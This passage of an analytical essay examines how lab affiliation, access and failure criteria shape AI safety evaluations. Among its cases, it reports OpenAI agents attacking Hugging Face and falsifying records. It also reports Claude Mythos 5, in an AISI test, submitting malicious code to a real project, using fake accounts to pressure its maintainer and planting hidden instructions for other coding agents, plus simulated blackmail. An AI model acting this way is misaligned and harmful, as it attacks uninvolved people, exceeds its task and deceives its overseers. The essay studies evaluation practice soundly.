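The other 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, although OpenAI had turned off some of its cybersecurity safeguards for the tests. An outsider could give the public version impossible tasks and see whether it cheats. An outsider would find it much harder to reproduce the conditions in which the group behaviour emerged, with tens of thousands of agents on shared company systems. But METR notes that improvised message boards have appeared in incidents with other companies' agents, so a warning could also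 have come from outside OpenAI's records.

Several OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the company's models had tended to create such boards since at least May, two months before the attack. An embedded evaluator with access to those records might have warned of the danger, though OpenAI's own staff did not prevent the break-in. METR investigated after the attack, so its work is good evidence that internal records help explain an incident, but weaker evidence that an outsider would have recognised the danger in time.

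The investigation also showed that findings depend heavily on who selects the records. OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators described gaps in the data, the company supplied an overlapping set of 1,196, chosen with a simple search for agents that had used the board. To check the new set, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The additional records led them to expand and revise their report significantly.

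Agents had falsified entries in at least 7% of the transcripts. The investigators found only small, obvious tests of falsification, but could not rule out subtler tampering. AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, did much of the analysis. The work used about $400,000 worth of free API credits from OpenAI, a cost few university teams could cover.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks investigators should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. At OpenAI, the investigators read transcripts and spoke with nine researchers in some depth, but they could not run the main model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident. Their agreement with the company also excluded questions about how the behaviour arose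 in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern and how well the safeguards had worked. They learned a great deal about what the agents did but much less about how to prevent a recurrence.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. The investigators' private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. It also removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. METR says that any other important removals are noted in the report. But it acknowledges that it worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some judgement calls during drafting and editing. METR stands by its conclusions, but its admission is direct evidence that the need for future access can influence how evaluators write.

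### Which questions need inside access

Researchers mainly need a company's help to study its real users, its unreleased models or events on its systems. They can usually find out how a public model responds to a particular request without that help. The table applies this distinction to the cases above and to some common questions in safety evaluation.

| Question | What researchers need |
|---|---|
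| Does a public chatbot give dangerous advice? | The public product |
| Does a chatbot's voice affect how dependent people become on it? | Volunteers and an API |
| How many real users show signs of dependence? | Usage logs |
| Would changing Facebook's feed change its users' attitudes? | Control over the live feed |
| Why did a lab's internal agents attack another company? | Internal transcripts and interviews with staff |
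| How did the agents become willing to do it? | Training records and the model itself |

Whether researchers need a company's help depends partly on the company. Bluesky, a smaller social network, supports custom ranking algorithms, so researchers can randomly assign its users to different feeds without relying on the network's own algorithm. When a lab publishes its models' weights, researchers can also run many experiments without its help.

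Researchers can also use a company's data without writing the paper with its employees. Bagchi and colleagues had a data-sharing agreement with Meta, but the company did not fund, oversee or review their work. Other academics can also apply to use data from the election study through a secure archive at the University of Michigan. They need ethical approval and their institution's signature on a data agreement, and they must be studying elections or checking the original findings. They cannot use archived data to run a new experiment on the live product, but researchers with fewer obligations to the company can use it to check the work of those who had inside access.

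Labs could do something similar with labels from user conversations or transcripts of serious incidents. Conversations would be the harder case, because they can reveal who someone is even without names. Incident transcripts may contain few personal details, but they can expose trade secrets and methods of attack. Either way, the lab would have to keep supplying new data. When Bagchi and colleagues published their critique in 2024, Meta had not updated the dataset behind it since 2022.

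## Whether null and unfavourable results get published

Access to a company's systems helps the public only if someone publishes the findings. Academics and labs both leave results unpublished, but they have reasons to withhold different ones. A professor who finds that a popular chatbot gives dangerous advice can expect interest from journals and perhaps from newspapers. If the chatbot passes the professor's tests, few editors will want the paper, and the professor may never write it. A pass is good advertising for a lab, but a serious failure can drive away customers or attract regulators.

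Neither incentive applies to everyone. Researchers inside labs can build a reputation by discovering failures, and an academic who has invented a safeguard wants it to work. But if the incentives are at all common, published papers will give a misleading picture of what each side found.

### Two distorted records from the same results

An invented example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose a lab and a group of universities each run 100 evaluations, and each gets 30 unfavourable results and 70 favourable ones. The lab publishes all its favourable results and half of its unfavourable ones. The universities publish all their unfavourable results and half of their favourable ones.

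The lab's record then has 85 results, of which 15 (18%) are unfavourable. The universities' record has 65, of which 30 (46%) are unfavourable. The two sides found the same thing, but a reader might conclude that the lab used lenient tests.

The general rule is easiest to write in odds, meaning the number of unfavourable results divided by the number of favourable ones:

published odds = true odds × (share of unfavourable results published ÷ share of favourable results published)

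In this example, the true odds of an unfavourable result are 30 to 70, or 0.43. The lab publishes unfavourable results at half the rate of favourable ones, which halves the odds in its published record to 0.21. The universities publish them at twice the rate, which doubles the odds to 0.86. Secrecy alone does not distort the record, because if a lab published a random tenth of its evaluations, about 30% of those would still be unfavourable.

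Whether a mixed team publishes a result depends largely on who can block the paper. Suppose such a team also ran 100 evaluations with the same results, each side had the preferences described above, and either side could block publication.

| | Lab | Universities | Mixed team, either side can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfavourable results published | 15 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
| Favourable results published | 70 of 70 | 35 of 70 | 35 of 70 |
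| Unfavourable share of the record | 18% | 46% | 30% |

The mixed team's published record would match the true rate, but half of its work would go unpublished. The match is exact only because the preferences invented for the two sides are equal and opposite. If only the lab's side could block papers, the mixed team's record would look like the lab's.

Nobody can put real numbers into this formula for AI safety because nobody has a list of the unpublished evaluations. The available evidence comes from other fields, gaps in companies' reports, and a few cases that became public.

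### Publication bias in academic research

Publication bias means that some results get published more often than others. In most fields it favours positive results, in which researchers find the effect they were looking for. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) collects several measurements of this bias. In a sample of more than 4,600 papers from many disciplines, the share with positive results exceeded 80% after 1999 and peaked at 88.6% in 2005.

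The most useful comparison is between standard papers and Registered Reports, which journals guarantee to publish whatever the result. In psychology, 96% of 152 standard papers reported positive results, compared with 44% of 71 Registered Reports.

Some of that gap may arise because Registered Reports test less likely hypotheses. The format protects researchers if they fail to reproduce an earlier finding, so it may especially appeal to those who doubt the finding. Still, it is hard to believe that psychologists' hypotheses are normally right 96% of the time, and the gap is wide enough that selection could account for much of it.

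Journals are only partly to blame. Lee also cites a study of experiments funded by the US National Science Foundation, which found that researchers never wrote up about two-thirds of the null results. A journal that promised to welcome null results would not get these written up unless researchers also expected some reward for doing so.

Machine learning has a similar problem. According to Lee, a review of 82 articles on using machine learning to solve fluid equations found that 93% claimed to beat traditional methods. Of those claims, 79% relied on a comparison with a weak version of the traditional method.

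For safety evaluation, the important question is which results count as positive. Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, distinguish two kinds of negative result in machine learning. Sometimes a new method fails to beat existing ones, and its inventors often abandon the work. Other times researchers show that an established method performs worse than people expected. Karl and colleagues argue that the second kind is better regarded and published more often, but this is their judgement, and they did not count papers. They acknowledge that some of their own papers may have been rejected for uncompetitive results, which gives them a stake in the argument.

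A university study that exposes a failure in ChatGPT is probably easier to publish than one in which ChatGPT passes, because it challenges an established product and the researchers found what they were looking for. Ordinary publication bias should therefore make published academic research on commercial models less favourable to the labs than the full set of results.

The same bias should make safeguards look more effective than they are. If an academic team designs a filter to block harmful requests and it does not work, the team has the kind of negative result that Karl and colleagues say usually goes unpublished. Academic papers might therefore exaggerate both how often models fail and how well the proposed remedies work. This is an inference from the incentives, and nobody appears to have tested it on safety papers.

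Null results sometimes get published because they share a paper with a more striking finding. The Mount Sinai team that tested ChatGPT Health reported 128 emergency answers with no undertriage in the same paper as the product's headline failure rate. If the product had passed every test, the team would have had much less to interest a journal.

Machine learning has been slow to adopt the remedies used elsewhere. Karl and colleagues write that an online journal for negative results has had little activity in recent years, although a workshop on the subject at a major conference was still running in 2023. Preregistration has not caught on either, which they attribute partly to how fast the field moves and how much flexibility researchers need.

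### What sponsors do to medical research

The best measurements of a company's effect on published results come from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, covers 75 papers that compared drug and device studies sponsored by the manufacturer with studies that had other sponsors. The sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. For example, if half of the other studies reported that the product worked, about 64% of the sponsored ones would.

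Suppression of unfavourable results is only one possible explanation for the difference. A manufacturer can also compare its drug with a weak alternative, or pay for trials only when it expects success. Lundh and colleagues found that the usual checks on a trial's quality did not explain the difference, so a sponsored trial can pass those checks and still belong to a biased set of trials.

The evidence on harms is a closer parallel to AI safety evaluation, but there is much less of it. Lundh and colleagues could combine only four papers on whether sponsored studies reported harms differently, and the result was too imprecise to show a difference in either direction.

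Many drug trials must be listed in a public registry before they begin, so researchers can look for trials whose results were never reported. AI safety evaluations have no comparable registry, so a lab that shelved half of its unfavourable tests would leave much less evidence than a drug company that did the same. The medical figures are a reason to suspect that labs also withhold unfavourable results, but not an estimate of how often they do.

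### What developers leave out of their reports

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) directly compares companies with outsiders. The researchers collected 186 reports that developers issued when releasing models, along with 248 later sources, mostly by third parties. They looked for evaluations of seven topics: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content.

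Each report received a score from 0 to 3 on each topic: 0 for no mention of an evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 for a result with enough detail to interpret. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64.

The search method accounts for some of the apparent enormous gap. The researchers included a developer's report because the developer had released a model, and they scored it 0 on every topic it left out. To find third-party papers, they searched for phrases such as "evaluating foundation models on" followed by one of the topics, and kept only peer-reviewed work. They also searched for public leaderboards by topic. A third-party source found this way was almost certain to evaluate the topic, usually in detail.

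Suppose a company scores a perfect 3 on three of the seven topics and 0 on the four it ignores. Its average is 9 ÷ 7, or 1.29. Three outside papers, each covering a different one of those three topics equally well, would average 3. The outsiders would appear more than twice as thorough, although both sides covered the same topics in the same detail. Reuel and colleagues also found a gap on every topic separately, but those comparisons have the same problem, because a developer that publishes nothing on a topic still counts as a zero.

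Their data also allow a fairer comparison, between companies and universities that have released their own models. Reports from both entered the data in the same way. At release, the academic developers averaged 0.77 and the companies 0.56. (The average for all developers is also 0.77, probably because it includes papers they published later.) Only eight models came from academic developers, so this small gap could easily be chance. But it suggests that the low scores have more to do with releasing a model than with working for a company, since universities also seem reluctant to list the faults of a model they have just built.

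The scores measure how much detail a report contains, not whether the evaluation was sound. The study also leaves out joint evaluations with METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, because these concern other dangers, such as biological weapons. Labs may well report more about those dangers, which feature prominently in their own safety policies.

The interviews are better evidence of motive. In September 2025 the researchers spoke with ten people who worked for companies and nonprofits that develop models. One said that, given the political climate, bias is "something we downplay". Another said that the environment had become a touchy subject and that companies would rather report nothing than look bad. A third reason was commercial, as evaluations often go ahead only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics or satisfy a regulator.

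Changes in reporting over time fit these accounts. Meta reported bias evaluations in some detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for the most recent release in the study. Across the industry, reporting of environmental costs fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. Companies had already shown that they could measure energy use, so a lack of methods cannot explain the drop.

Other omissions had more innocent explanations. Interviewees complained that good tests for some topics do not exist and that there are too few staff to run them. A zero can mean that the developer never ran the test, or that it ran the test and did not publish the result. Only withholding a result is suppression, though a company that avoids a test because it fears the result leaves the public knowing almost as little. Ten interviews cannot show how common it is for companies to withhold results or avoid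 tests for this reason.

### Reports of suppression and the companies' replies

Journalists and courts have uncovered a few cases in which companies allegedly held back research. Only one directly concerns the safety of AI models.

In *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* (2025), WIRED reported that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish findings about economic harm AI might do, such as job losses. At least two members of its economic research team had left. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message that the team faced a tension between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company should not avoid hard subjects but should also build solutions, because it puts the technology into the world. OpenAI also said it had expanded its economic research.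 Both accounts could be true, since a company can publish more research overall while becoming more selective about unfavourable findings.

According to the Financial Times article *DeepMind slows down research releases to keep competitive edge in AI race* (2025), Google DeepMind had introduced a stricter review of papers and a six-month delay for strategically important work on generative AI. One researcher said the company had blocked a paper showing that its Gemini model compared poorly with rivals. Another said it had stopped a paper on weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT for fear of appearing to attack a competitor. A person close to the company denied that it blocks papers about security flaws and said it publishes them after giving the affected developer time to fix the problem.

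The second DeepMind example suggests that a lab may have reasons not to publish bad news about a rival. If each company fears retaliation, they may all soften their criticism of one another. Most comparisons that show one company doing worse than another would then come from outsiders.

The third case is an internal Meta project from 2020, which Reuters described in *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025). According to lawyers for US school districts suing the company, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta then ended the project, and said it did so because the study's method was flawed.

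That explanation could be true. People in such a study know they have given up Facebook, and may report feeling better because they expect to. But Meta could have published the result and disclosed this weakness, as academics routinely do. A company that applies a stricter standard to unwelcome findings than to welcome ones will publish a biased set of results, even if each objection is reasonable.

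These accounts rely on former employees, unnamed sources and lawyers arguing a case. But labs have also published many damaging results themselves. Anthropic reported that Claude and competitors' models sometimes resorted to blackmail in simulated workplaces. Anthropic and two outside partners also published signs that troubling conversations with Claude had become more common. OpenAI has disclosed safety incidents involving its own agents and worked with MIT on research linking heavy use of ChatGPT to loneliness.

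Labs also publish null results. In *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), OpenAI gave 50 biology experts and 50 students tasks related to making a biological weapon. Participants with GPT-4 did slightly better than those with only the internet, but the difference was not statistically significant. A company has little reason to hide a result like this, since it suggests the product adds little danger.

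Publishing a damaging result is stronger evidence of a lab's candour when nobody else could have discovered the problem. OpenAI could hardly have kept the Hugging Face break-in secret, because the victim was another company. Anthropic could easily have said nothing about the trend in its users' private conversations. So labs do not suppress every embarrassing result, but readers cannot tell from the published ones what fraction of the total they are.

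### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Outside partners sometimes see private results as well as public ones. The best recent example is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. This matters for safety because a lab whose models help build their successors may develop models faster than anyone can test them.

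According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free for data analysis.

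METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Part of the evidence was that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration and stressed how uncertain this was.

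Anthropic let METR publish these conclusions but, METR writes, "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, and details of forecasts and of possible bottlenecks. METR could still say that the redactions mattered and describe in general terms what they covered.

The public therefore learned of the result but could not check it. Anthropic said it withheld the details because they could help other developers go faster. That is a plausible safety argument as well as a commercial one, since a method for speeding up AI research would be dangerous in a race between labs. Nobody outside can tell how much of the withheld evidence would help other developers in this way.

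*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes one case in which private and public versions of a report could be compared. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described its research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

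The public statement was literally consistent with the central estimate, so this was hardly a cover-up. But it left out the company's doubts, which made the situation look more settled than the company's own staff believed. The factor of 2 also mattered. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

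A result can also be missing because the check that would have produced it was cancelled. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped the check midway through the project, before METR had reached any conclusion. The result might have been favourable to Anthropic, and the company might simply have wanted to protect a trade secret. The dropped check would not have been included in a count of redacted passages, and the public knows about it only because METR mentioned it.

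METR also disclosed some pressures on itself. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

Liam Byrne, the chair of a House of Commons committee, asked Anthropic for the report without redactions. On 4 December the company's head of UK and Ireland, Pip White (2026), refused, while accepting that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day that commercial secrets were no obstacle to sharing the report in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December. His point is a good one, because Anthropic's reason for withholding the evidence from competitors does not by itself explain why a legislature could not read it under suitable protection.

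Observers disagree about whether the exchange was worthwhile. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them if there would have been no report without them. Six weeks earlier, METR's Ajeya Cotra (2026) had argued in a personal capacity, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, that safety standards cannot develop if people must rely on opaque judgement. The science of these risks is young, and auditors have no settled methods to apply. A published verdict is a weak substitute for the evidence when experts interpret that evidence differently, as METR's team did in this case.

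METR's earlier evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 shows that redactions can be less extensive. Lucas Sato, who worked on it, listed what the report left out: details of a checklist of assurances from the company, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. None of this affected the conclusions. But the evaluation concerned the model's abilities, which are easier to describe without revealing how a company does its research.

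In May 2026, METR (2026) published an unfavourable review of Anthropic's February risk report. METR found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR considered too small and badly framed to provide much evidence about overall risk. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the February report depended heavily on non-public evidence, some of which METR had seen through other work with the company.

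After this criticism, Anthropic gave METR deeper access in August and announced in October that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) mentions that the November report prompted alarm among researchers and calls for new regulation, both unwelcome to the company. The case shows that an outside partner can publish criticism and be invited back, but one lab's treatment of one prominent evaluator cannot establish a pattern, and dropping METR would itself have been embarrassing.

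### A null result on novices in biology

The biology trial by Hong and colleagues found no significant benefit from AI for novices working in a laboratory. This null result suited the AI companies, and the paper appeared six months after the trial ended.

The title page lists ten of the paper's twelve authors at Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, one at METR and one as independent. None worked for an AI lab, so this was not a mixed team, even though the participants used models without safety classifiers, which ordinarily requires the developers' help.

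The labs were involved through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, which was one of the study's funders. Sentinel Bio was another. Each had a representative on an advisory board that commented on the design, considered the ethical risks of publishing and authorised publication. The funders had no authority over the study's design or conduct, but the labs' industry body was represented on the board that decided whether the results would be published.

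There is no sign that the board changed anything, and several features of the trial would have made interference harder. The researchers registered their main outcome before the participants began and their statistical plan before they knew who had used AI. The people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. After the trial, the researchers lowered the amount of virus that participants needed to make to succeed, but they still did not know who was in which group when they did this.

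The paper also reports evidence that was less comfortable for the labs, which the researchers could have left out if they had wanted to please the funders. People with AI got further on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. A later analysis that combined all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers label this analysis as unplanned.

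The null result is more reassuring if the trial had high power, meaning a good chance of detecting a real effect. Before the trial, the researchers expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks, but only 6.6% and 5.2% did. With so few successes, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it would probably have missed an increase that many people would consider alarming.

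Hong and colleagues state this limitation clearly, but a reader who sees only "no significant difference" could mistake a weak test for proof of safety. Publishing null results corrects the record only if readers learn how large an effect had to be for each study to detect it. Otherwise, a lab could publish many small studies that were never likely to find a problem.

It is harder to know whether the results would have been published if the AI group had done far better. An industry body might have disliked the publicity, but the biosecurity experts on the board could also have had honest reasons to withhold the results, since a detailed account of how beginners succeeded might help somebody make a virus. In this field, the most unfavourable results are also the easiest to justify keeping secret. Preregistration would not fully solve this, because the service the researchers used lets them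 keep their plans private. A board could remove most of the doubt by promising, before a trial starts, to publish both groups' success rates whatever they are and to withhold only the laboratory details.

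## Whether affiliation changes what counts as a failure

Even a team that publishes all its results has decided which answers count as failures. Two teams can therefore report very different failure rates from the same model and transcripts without either making a mistake or hiding anything.

### One test, three failure rates

Suppose a team sends a model 1,000 harmful requests, such as questions about how to make a poison. The model gives some relevant help in 120 cases. In 40 of those, the help is usable, meaning it would bring someone closer to causing harm. The company runs a filter that blocks dangerous answers before users see them, but the filter misses eight of the 40 usable ones.

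| What counts as a failure | Failures | Failure rate | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any relevant help | 120 | 12% | How often does the model fail to refuse? |
| Usable help | 40 | 4% | How often would the model help someone who had got around the filter? |
| Usable help that passes the filter | 8 | 0.8% | How often does the product, as sold, help someone cause harm? |

All of these figures are correct. The 0.8% is relevant to a lab deciding whether to release the product, and the 4% to anyone worried about stolen weights. The 12% is a poor measure of danger because it includes answers no more useful than an encyclopedia entry, but the developer can use it to see how often the model's refusal training failed.

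The criterion for failure can also change which of two models looks safer. Suppose a competitor's model looks safer than the first when any relevant help counts as a failure (7% of cases against 12%). It could still look more dangerous if only usable help counts (5% against 4%), and safer again if the usable help must also get past each model's own filter (0.5% against 0.8%).

Even the lowest figure applies only to people who ask once and give up. If every attempt had an independent 0.8% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have about an 8% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.992^10), and someone who tried 100 times would have about a 55% chance. In practice the attempts would not be independent, since some requests would always fail and others would nearly always work.

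University researchers can normally test only the filtered product, while a lab can measure all three rates and choose which to report. The lab will therefore not necessarily report 0.8% and the university 12%. A low rate in an academic paper may reflect limited access more than leniency.

### Three bias tests and the same five models

Differences in method alone can make real tests disagree in this way. In *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?*, Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues (2025) used three common methods to rank five language models for bias about gender and nationality: IBM's Granite, Google's Flan-T5, Mistral Large, and a large and a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Three of the four authors worked only at IBM, and the fourth worked at both IBM and EPFL, a Swiss university, so the team was only just mixed.

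One method was BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions that test whether a model relies on stereotypes. A question might describe a young man and an elderly man, give no evidence about either one's memory, and ask which has trouble remembering things. The researchers considered a model less biased if it answered more questions correctly.

In another test, the models answered about 350 loaded questions per topic (for example, why women are too dramatic). The large Llama model rated every answer from 0 (extremely biased) to 10 (entirely unbiased), and any answer below 6 counted as biased.

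The remaining method compared the tone of replies. The researchers gave the models sentences that were identical except for a nationality, a name or a word such as "woman", and used a separate program to measure how positive the replies were. They defined a model's bias as the largest difference in tone between any two groups.

The rankings differed widely by method. On nationality, the small Llama came last on BBQ, second with the Llama judge and third on tone, while Mistral Large did well only on BBQ. On gender, Flan-T5 came first with the judge and last on tone. Meta could have cited one widely used method to rank its small model second of the five on nationality, and a competitor could have cited another to rank it last.

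One BBQ question shows how this happened. Someone takes a British friend and an Iranian friend to an event and regrets inviting the British one, who was rude to everyone. The question is who is a rude guest. The small Llama replied that the question was unanswerable, and BBQ marked this wrong because the expected answer was the British friend. Berrayana and colleagues point out that being rude once does not make someone a rude person, so the cautious answer was arguably better. The other two methods tended to reward such caution.

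Some of the judge's scores were also odd. One question was why men are obsessed with sports. Flan-T5's answer, that they are competitive, scored 7. A Llama model's answer, that the obsession is a complex phenomenon with cultural and psychological causes, scored 5. The threshold was 6, so the short stereotype passed and the more careful answer failed. Both would have passed at 5 and failed at 8.

The researchers chose the threshold by reading answers. One answer rated 5 still reinforced a stereotype about unfaithful men, so they set the threshold above 5. This was reasonable, but they acknowledge that the choice was "inherently subjective" and could affect the results.

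The rankings are weaker evidence than these examples. The researchers ranked only five models and compared the rankings by eye. They also reported each model's distance from the group average in standard deviations, which can make small differences look large. BBQ had thousands of questions and the other tests only a few hundred, so chance probably affected some methods' results more than others. Still, the same people ran every test on the same models, so differences in affiliation cannot explain why the methods produced different rankings.

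### Two accounts of Claude Mythos 5's attack

A government institute and a lab have also assessed the same event. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking abilities of several models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The models had to find a protected piece of data, called a flag, in a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and turned off the safeguards that normally block hacking. According to Cyber Daily, AISI had also set up the task incorrectly, leaving no apparent solution.

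In the worst case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people use. It submitted the code to a real open-source project unrelated to the test. It then created several fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, the person who approves changes. It also tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

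AISI and Anthropic published their assessments on the same day in October. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) accepts that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) gives AISI's count as 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of 122 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The two counts are compatible, but readers would form different impressions from "nine runs", "17 actions" and "21% of runs".

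The table sets the main points of the two accounts side by side.

| | Järviniemi and colleagues and other AISI statements | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted facts | Internet on, safeguards off, real people targeted | The same |
| Conduct called a failure | Malicious code, fake accounts, hidden instructions, invalid reasoning, actions at odds with the model's own judgement | Actions outside the task, and fake identities used to pressure the maintainer |
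| Explanation | Probably "motivated reasoning" in favour of finishing the task, with AISI's test design partly to blame | In a similar incident, reasoning biased towards treating real targets as simulated |
| Severity | "A serious incident" | "A severe form of dishonesty" |

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of the model's reasoning. Mythos 5 had repeatedly described the maintainer as a simulated character, so the AISI researchers wanted to know whether it had made an honest mistake. An agent on a long task periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then let the model continue from the edited summary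 in a simulation, where it could do no damage.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said when asked that the attack would be harmful and outside its task. It still attacked in every run with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs. An honest mistake about the maintainer can hardly explain those three attacks.

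Järviniemi and colleagues then examined the reasons Mythos 5 gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, the model often concluded that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, but human programmers who use Claude keep such files too. The researchers listed 15 kinds of reasoning they considered clearly invalid. Every instance they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which they present as evidence of motivated reasoning. They suspect the cause is training that rewards finishing tasks, but describe the evidence for this as indirect because they lack information about how Anthropic trained the model.

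### How AISI's own criteria affect its findings

Even within AISI's report, the number of models that fail depends on the criterion. The researchers repeated the experiment with other models and looked for cases in which a model attacked despite saying, when asked, that the attack would harm real people. Six of seven models did this frequently. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap between what a model said and what it did in just three models: Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5.

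In a larger evaluation, the researchers tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges. They divided a supply-chain attack into five stages, from investigating an outsider to trying to deliver malicious code. All eight models failed if investigating an outsider counts as a failure. Seven sometimes developed and tested an attack, and six sometimes tried to deliver one. The AISI researchers consider the earliest stages to have no effects outside the test, so a stricter rule would have counted investigation alone as a failure.

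Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Opus 5 did so in 1% and Mythos 5.1, a later version of Mythos 5, in 0.3%. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did.

Those two zeros mean different things. When GPT-5.5 stopped short of an attack, the main reason it gave in its reasoning was practical obstacles, such as difficulty opening an account. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside its task. A criterion based only on actions gives both models a perfect score, although GPT-5.5 might well attack if the obstacles were smaller.

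GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated. AISI still counted its attacks as failures because they were outside the task the model had been given, though one could argue that attacking a target known to be fake is not a failure. AISI recommends that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation, partly because some models also say this during real use. This rule is defensible, but a lab could prefer a different one in good faith.

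AISI applied its strict criterion to OpenAI's models as well as Anthropic's. Its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that, in tests before Astra's public release, the model carried out such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

### Where Anthropic was as harsh as the institute

Anthropic described Mythos 5's conduct about as harshly as AISI did overall, and more harshly than some of AISI's wording, whereas a milder description would be expected if a lab's affiliation softened its judgement. In August, according to The Record, AISI described signs of "novel, potentially deceptive behaviors". In October, Anthropic called the conduct a severe form of dishonesty, with no "potentially". Out-Law, however, quotes AISI as saying that it had never before seen "deception of this severity" aimed unprompted at a real person.

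At first, Anthropic's statement in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) emphasised the need for a conversation about "how to safely evaluate increasingly capable AI agents". This directed attention to testing methods, and so partly to AISI. By October the company had studied the transcripts and was criticising its own model. It may have changed its mind after seeing more evidence, but a mild assessment would also have looked bad beside AISI's.

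AISI had run a test in which a model attacked a member of the public, so it had a motive to protect its reputation by blaming the model. Anthropic had a motive to blame the test. Yet AISI admitted that its design choices had enabled the behaviour "to some degree". In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said the common failure in this and similar incidents was a lack of monitoring. "You just don't test without monitoring," he said. Whether the July attack was mainly a failure of the model or of the test depends on what counts as a failure, and a university team independent of the labs would face the same question.

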